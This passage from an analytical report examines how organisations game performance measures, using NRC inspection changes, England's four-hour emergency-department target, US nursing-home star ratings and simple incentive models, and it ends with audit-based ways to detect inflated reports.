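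The commissioners approved the changes on 25 March with some modifications (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work, but made it smaller and less frequent. They also cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed, from an average of 280 hours a year to 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver supported a reduction but acknowledged that these inspections find hidden weaknesses before they become serious.

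There is a reasonable case for the cuts. Precursors and scrams have fallen much more than inspection hours had before the cuts, and inspectors will remain at every plant. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 12 white findings on problem-solving, and none came from the team inspections of that area. But King also lists drawbacks, including that inspectors may miss hidden problems or take longer to notice declining performance. The cuts also reduced hours for the review for boric acid corrosion, which caused the damage at Davis-Besse.

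The NRC is also ending its separate procedure for checking the indicators that plant owners report and moving the important parts into other inspections. Few of the checks under that procedure had ever changed an indicator's colour. This could mean owners report accurately, but they may do so partly because they expect someone to check.

Another change affects which problems inspectors publish as findings. They publish a problem only if they judge it "more than minor". The NRC's regions used to make this yes/no judgement so differently that their numbers of green findings varied widely. Training narrowed the gap, but the staff still considered the question too subjective. Under the new rule, a problem generally must have had an actual effect, such as disabling safety equipment. This should make inspectors more consistent, but it will also reduce the number of published findings even if the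 plants stay the same. Outsiders will find it harder to see small problems that together might have revealed a declining plant.

The staff aim to finish assessing the changes in December 2028. Scrams will show up in the figures by then, but corrosion like that at Davis-Besse takes years to develop and could take longer to find with fewer inspections.

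## Hospital waiting times and nursing-home stars

Emergency departments and nursing homes serve millions of people a year, so researchers can use statistics to look for gaming in their records instead of relying on a few known cases. England judged emergency departments by a yes/no measure of whether each patient left within four hours. The United States rates nursing homes from one to five stars.

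### The four-hour rule

The British government announced the four-hour rule in 2000, and it took effect in all English public hospitals in 2004. A hospital had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of its emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the required percentage to 95% in 2010. The rule therefore had two thresholds, a time limit for each patient's stay and a minimum percentage of the hospital's patients who had to fall within it.

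Managers who consistently missed the target were likely to lose their jobs, according to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019). In 2011/12, a hospital that fell below 95% in any week also paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, while it earned only about $140 for treating an average patient. Suppose a hospital sees 1,400 emergency patients in a week and gets 94% of them out on time. The other 84 stay too long, so it pays $25,200. Getting 14 more patients out on time would bring it to 95% and save the full amount, or $1,800 for each of the 14.

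In a research summary on VoxEU, an economics site, Gruber and his co-authors report that more than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. Many departments used software that tracked each patient's stay and alerted staff as the limit approached.

The official percentage did not show how much hospitals depended on this last-minute rush. *Performing or not performing* compares two hospitals whose patients had similar ages and arrival times. In 2014/15, 4.7% of patients at one hospital and 4.5% at the other stayed too long, so both met the target by about the same margin. But 20.8% of patients at the first hospital left in the last 20 minutes before the limit, compared with 8.6% at the second. A small delay, such as a late blood test, would have pushed many more patients over the limit at the first hospital.

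### How hospitals met the limit

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) cites official figures in which the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. It also describes five ways hospitals gamed the rule or a related one.

| What hospitals did | How it helped them meet the target | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Moved patients out just before four hours | Fewer stays counted as too long | Shorter waits, but perhaps rushed decisions |
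| Brought in extra staff while performance was being measured | Shorter stays in the measured period | Better care, but only temporarily |
| Cancelled planned operations in the same period | Freed beds and staff | Delayed surgery |
| Kept patients in ambulances outside | The four hours started later | Longer real waits, and fewer ambulances for other emergencies |
| Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds | Met a separate 12-hour limit on waiting for a bed | No real improvement |

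Some of these responses were only partly gaming, since extra staff helped the patients who came that week. Keeping people in ambulances, however, improved the recorded waiting times while making the service worse.

Some of the records may also have been wrong. In 2004/05, official figures showed 96% of patients within the limit, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had left within four hours. Patients may misremember, or count from a different moment than the hospital does. Nobody systematically audited the hospitals' data, so Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

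Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied all 155 hospital trusts in England and found large improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. Individual hospitals could still have behaved as Bevan and Hood describe, but the result makes it less likely that gaming explains most of the improvement.

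### Fewer deaths despite the distortion

Gruber and colleagues studied whether the rule helped patients, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, linked to death records. They had no reliable data from before the rule and no exempt hospitals for comparison, so they used the cluster of departures to estimate its effect.

The researchers first counted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts before 180 minutes and after 400 minutes to estimate how many would have left in each interval in between without the four-hour limit. The surplus of departures just before four hours, matched by a shortage afterwards, showed how many patients hospitals had hurried through. Those patients left 59 minutes sooner on average. Among everyone who left between 180 and 400 minutes, the average reduction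 was 21 minutes.

Measuring the effect on deaths was harder. Patients with long stays tend to be sicker, so moving some of them forward raises the death rate among those who leave just before four hours, even if the rule harms nobody. The researchers therefore subtracted the death rate they would expect from this change in the mix of patients:

$$\text{effect} = y - \left[\rho\, m_b + (1-\rho)\, m_a\right]$$

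$y$ is the observed death rate among patients who left in the hour before the limit, and $\rho$ is the share of them who would have left in that hour anyway. Without the rule, patients leaving in that hour would have a death rate of $m_b$, and those leaving after the limit would have a death rate of $m_a$. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.8, $m_b$ is 2.5% and $m_a$ is 4%. The mix of patients alone would produce a death rate of 2.8%. If the observed rate is 2.4%, the rule has reduced deaths by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%.

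These inputs are invented, but Gruber and colleagues did find that the rule reduced deaths within 30 days by 14%, and deaths within a year by 3.1%. They estimate that 17,800 patients in 2012/13 survived for at least 30 days because of the rule.

The rule also distorted medical decisions. The share of affected patients admitted to hospital rose by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%. Inpatient procedures and nights in hospital did not increase significantly, which suggests that many of these patients were admitted only to meet the time limit. Total costs rose by about 5%. If the benefit lasted one year and caused no later costs, each extra year of life cost about $43,000.

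The result assumes that staff did not choose which patients to hurry based on their risk of death. If doctors kept the most seriously ill patients past four hours, as the rule allowed for one patient in 20, the remaining patients would look healthier and the rule would appear to save lives even if it did not. Gruber and colleagues found no such selection by age or predicted risk of death. However, the information behind that prediction explained only 6% of the variation in deaths, so doctors could have noticed much that it missed. The researchers reply that usually only three or four patients were close to the limit at once, about one per doctor on duty, so staff had little opportunity to choose.

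The pattern of deaths also supports the explanation that shorter waits reduced mortality. Mortality fell most for the diagnoses where waits had fallen most, such as sepsis and stroke, which need quick treatment. Deaths from cancer, which an hour's delay would rarely affect, did not change significantly.

Other research is less clear. *National Emergency Access Targets* (Silk, 2024) cites a systematic review that found no evidence that the English rule changed the quality of care or the death rate in emergency departments. Gruber and colleagues counted deaths within 30 days, wherever they occurred, so both findings could be right. Australia introduced a similar limit. According to Open Forum, a study of 16 hospitals there found less overcrowding but was inconclusive about the limit's effect on deaths within 30 days. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*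 (Black, 2022) defends the English target because waits far beyond four hours increase deaths among admitted patients, which supports a limit on waiting but not four hours in particular.

### Five stars from three sources

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs large public health insurance programmes in the US, rates nursing homes in three areas. The first rating is based on violations recorded by government-certified inspectors who visit each home. The other two cover staffing and quality measures, such as how many residents have bedsores. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) covers 2009 to 2013, when homes reported the data for both of these themselves.

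CMS starts with a nursing home's star rating from inspections. It adds a star for a five-star rating in either self-reported area and subtracts a star for a one-star rating.

| Month | Inspection | Quality measures | Staffing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| April | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| June | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| July | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| October | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Moving from one star to two for quality raised the overall rating in July, but moving from two to three in October did not. The overall rating therefore had sharp thresholds, like the letter grades in the AI Safety Index.

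A nursing home could make much more money by inflating its rating. California homes with five stars made an average profit of $16.88 per resident per day, compared with $10.44 for those with three. For a home with 87 residents, the difference is about $205,000 a year. Better homes may be more profitable for other reasons, so an inflated rating would not necessarily bring in that much.

### The evidence of inflated reports

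Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes claiming four or five stars for quality rose from about 40% to 60%, while the distribution of inspection stars didn't change. This difference is less suspicious than it looks, because only the top 10% of homes in each state can get five stars for inspection, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *In reality, many of them are not really providing five-star services*. The share with five inspection stars could not have risen above that limit even if every home had improved.

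Across individual homes, Han and colleagues found that self-reported stars had a correlation of only about 0.2 with inspection stars from the same year and −0.09 with those from the next year. If the reported improvements were real, they argue, inspectors should have noticed them. But the correlations could also be weak because inspections and quality measures cover different things.

Complaints to California's health department provided a better test. Homes with five stars both from inspectors and overall averaged 2.4 complaints. Homes that inspectors gave three stars, but that reached five overall through their own reports, averaged 4.1, close to the 4.6 among homes that stayed at three.

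This suggests the extra stars often meant little. But among homes that inspectors gave four stars, those that gained a fifth averaged 2.8 complaints, significantly fewer than the rest, so some self-reports were informative. The test also somewhat favours the inspectors, because CMS had already used some of the same complaints in its ratings.

To estimate how many homes inflated their reports, the researchers defined an "honest" group of homes that had gained no stars from self-reporting and had fewer complaints than was typical for homes reporting similar results. They used this group to model the highest rating that each of the other homes could plausibly have earned. Of 3,033 yearly records outside the honest group, 184 (6%) showed a rating above that maximum. With a looser statistical standard, the figure was 12.5%. The published version gives a range of 6% to 8.5%.

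These estimates are uncertain because nobody observed the false reports directly. A home that honestly earned extra stars could look like a cheat, since the model learned only from homes that gained none. UConn Today's *Some Nursing Homes are Inflating Their Medicare Ratings* singles out larger, for-profit homes. But the researchers appear to have counted complaints without adjusting for the number of residents, which would have made large homes less likely to qualify as honest, whatever they reported.

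### When payroll records replaced self-reported staffing

The change in how CMS collected staffing data gives more direct evidence. Nursing homes used to report their own staffing for the two weeks before their yearly inspection, so a home could exaggerate or bring in extra workers when it expected inspectors. In April 2018, CMS began basing the staffing stars on payroll records, which cover every day and which auditors can check.

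In July 2018, Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News analysed the new data for more than 14,000 homes and found that seven in ten had lower reported staffing under the new method. The average decrease was 12%. Some of these homes may have reported truthfully about two unusually well-staffed weeks, so false reporting may not explain the whole drop. But the drop does show that the old figures were a poor guide to staffing during the rest of the year.

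The payroll data also allowed CMS to add a must-pass item. From July 2018, a home that recorded no registered nurse on seven or more days in a quarter automatically got one star for staffing. CMS lowered the threshold to four days in 2019. The old two-week reports would have missed most of those days. The quality measures still relied largely on homes' own assessments of their residents.

### Whom each reward moves

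Suppose an organisation must reach a threshold score to pass. Passing is worth 5 units of effort to it, and each point of real improvement takes 1 unit. An organisation 3 points short gains 2 units by improving. One 8 points short would lose 3 units by improving, so it does nothing or falsifies its score. An organisation already above the threshold has no reason to improve further.

Whether lying is worthwhile depends on how likely auditors are to catch it. Suppose a false report takes no effort to make, and the penalty for getting caught is 20 units. The expected penalty is 2 units if auditors catch one false report in ten, and 10 units if they catch half. The table shows the expected gain or loss from each choice.

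| Starting position | Improve honestly | Falsify, one in ten caught | Falsify, half caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points short | +2 | +3 | −5 |
| 8 points short | −3 | +3 | −5 |
| Already above | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Even an organisation that could pass honestly gains more by lying than by improving when there are few checks. Frequent checks lead it to improve, while the weaker organisation neither improves nor lies.

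Now suppose each point earns 1.2 units and there is no threshold. Every organisation then gains 0.2 units from each point of real improvement, including those far from the old threshold. But if better paperwork costs 0.5 units a point and better security costs 2, they will all improve their paperwork. A graded reward doesn't prevent lying either. With few checks, claiming three false points brings in 3.6 units for an expected penalty of 2, a gain of 1.6, while earning those points honestly gains only 0.6.

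The four-hour rule combined a pass/fail reward with a graded one. Hospitals had a reason to hurry a patient who had waited 3 hours and 50 minutes, but less reason to hurry one who had waited five hours and already counted as a failure. Yet the fine applied to each late patient, so a hospital well below the 95% target still saved money by getting more people out on time. England has nonetheless missed the target nationally since July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* (2019), and *The association between long emergency department stays and inpatient length of stay* reports that one Cambridge hospital managed only 60.1% in 2022. At that point, hospitals may be limited mainly by a lack of beds and staff, which a stronger incentive can't supply.

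In 2019, NHS England proposed measuring the average wait as well. This would give hospitals a reason to help patients who had already waited more than four hours, but hospitals could also reduce the average by treating minor injuries faster. The King's Fund, a health think tank, illustrated the problem with four imaginary departments that were badly run in different ways but all had an average wait of 173 minutes.

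### Neglected tasks and coarse grades

Rewarding one task can also draw effort away from others. Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) models a worker who divides effort between tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. If time spent on one task makes the other harder to do, a stronger reward for the measurable task reduces effort on the other. The employer may therefore do better to offer a weak reward or pay a fixed wage. For example, paying teachers for test scores could discourage them from teaching skills that the tests leave out.

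Bevan and Hood describe an English hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Adding more measures doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The government combined about 50 kinds of targets into a star rating for each hospital trust, but one study found no relation between the stars and the quality of adult critical care.

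A coarse scale can motivate more effort than a fine one. Dubey and Geanakoplos showed this theoretically in *Grading Exams: 100, 99, 98, … or A, B, C?* (2010) for students who care mainly about their class rank. Suppose a strong student scores 80 without studying and 95 with it, while a weaker student scores 50 without studying and 70 with it. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the stronger student always comes first, so neither can improve their rank by studying.

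If the teacher gives an A for 90 or more and a B for 60 to 89, a weaker student who studies can get a B and tie with a stronger student who doesn't study. The stronger student then has a reason to study for an A. Effort can change their ranks, so at least one of them will sometimes study.

The advantage depends on where the grade boundaries are and on how much people care about rank. Nursing homes compete for residents, so a similar effect is possible, but neither the star ratings nor the four-hour rule tested it. The model also assumes that students can't falsify their scores.

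### Separating the format from the data

The number of levels and the source of the data changed behaviour in different ways. The cluster of departures shows that the four-hour threshold determined where hospitals concentrated their effort. Gruber and colleagues found no such cluster in data from a large US hospital. They also checked whether the last digits of the recorded minutes were evenly spread, and estimated from this that staff had miscoded fewer than 1% of the English records. That test could miss careful falsification, but the accompanying jump in admissions shows that hospitals had changed what they did with patients as well as what they recorded.

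CMS kept five levels of staffing stars when it switched from nursing homes' own reports to payroll records, so the fall in most homes' reported staffing came from the change in data source. Defence contractors' inflated self-scores suggest that self-reporting also leads to overstatement on a scale with more than 300 possible points.

A threshold can also make false reports easier to find. Bevan and Hood cite an investigation of English ambulance services, which had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The investigation found signs that staff in a third of the services had "corrected" response times to just under the limit, producing a visible spike at eight minutes. Inflated nursing-home reports left no comparable mark in the ratings, so Han and colleagues had to look for outside evidence such as complaints.

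However, not every distorted judgement shows up as a spike. Anthropic makes only a few decisions about its capability thresholds, so outsiders couldn't use this method to detect the pressure Karnofsky described there.

Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data and less predictable checks. They compare these checks to speed cameras. Drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is on or what exact speed triggers it. Random checks would make lying riskier with either a checklist or a graded score. Keeping the exact threshold secret would make it harder for organisations to aim just above it, but those trying to comply honestly would not know how much improvement was enough.
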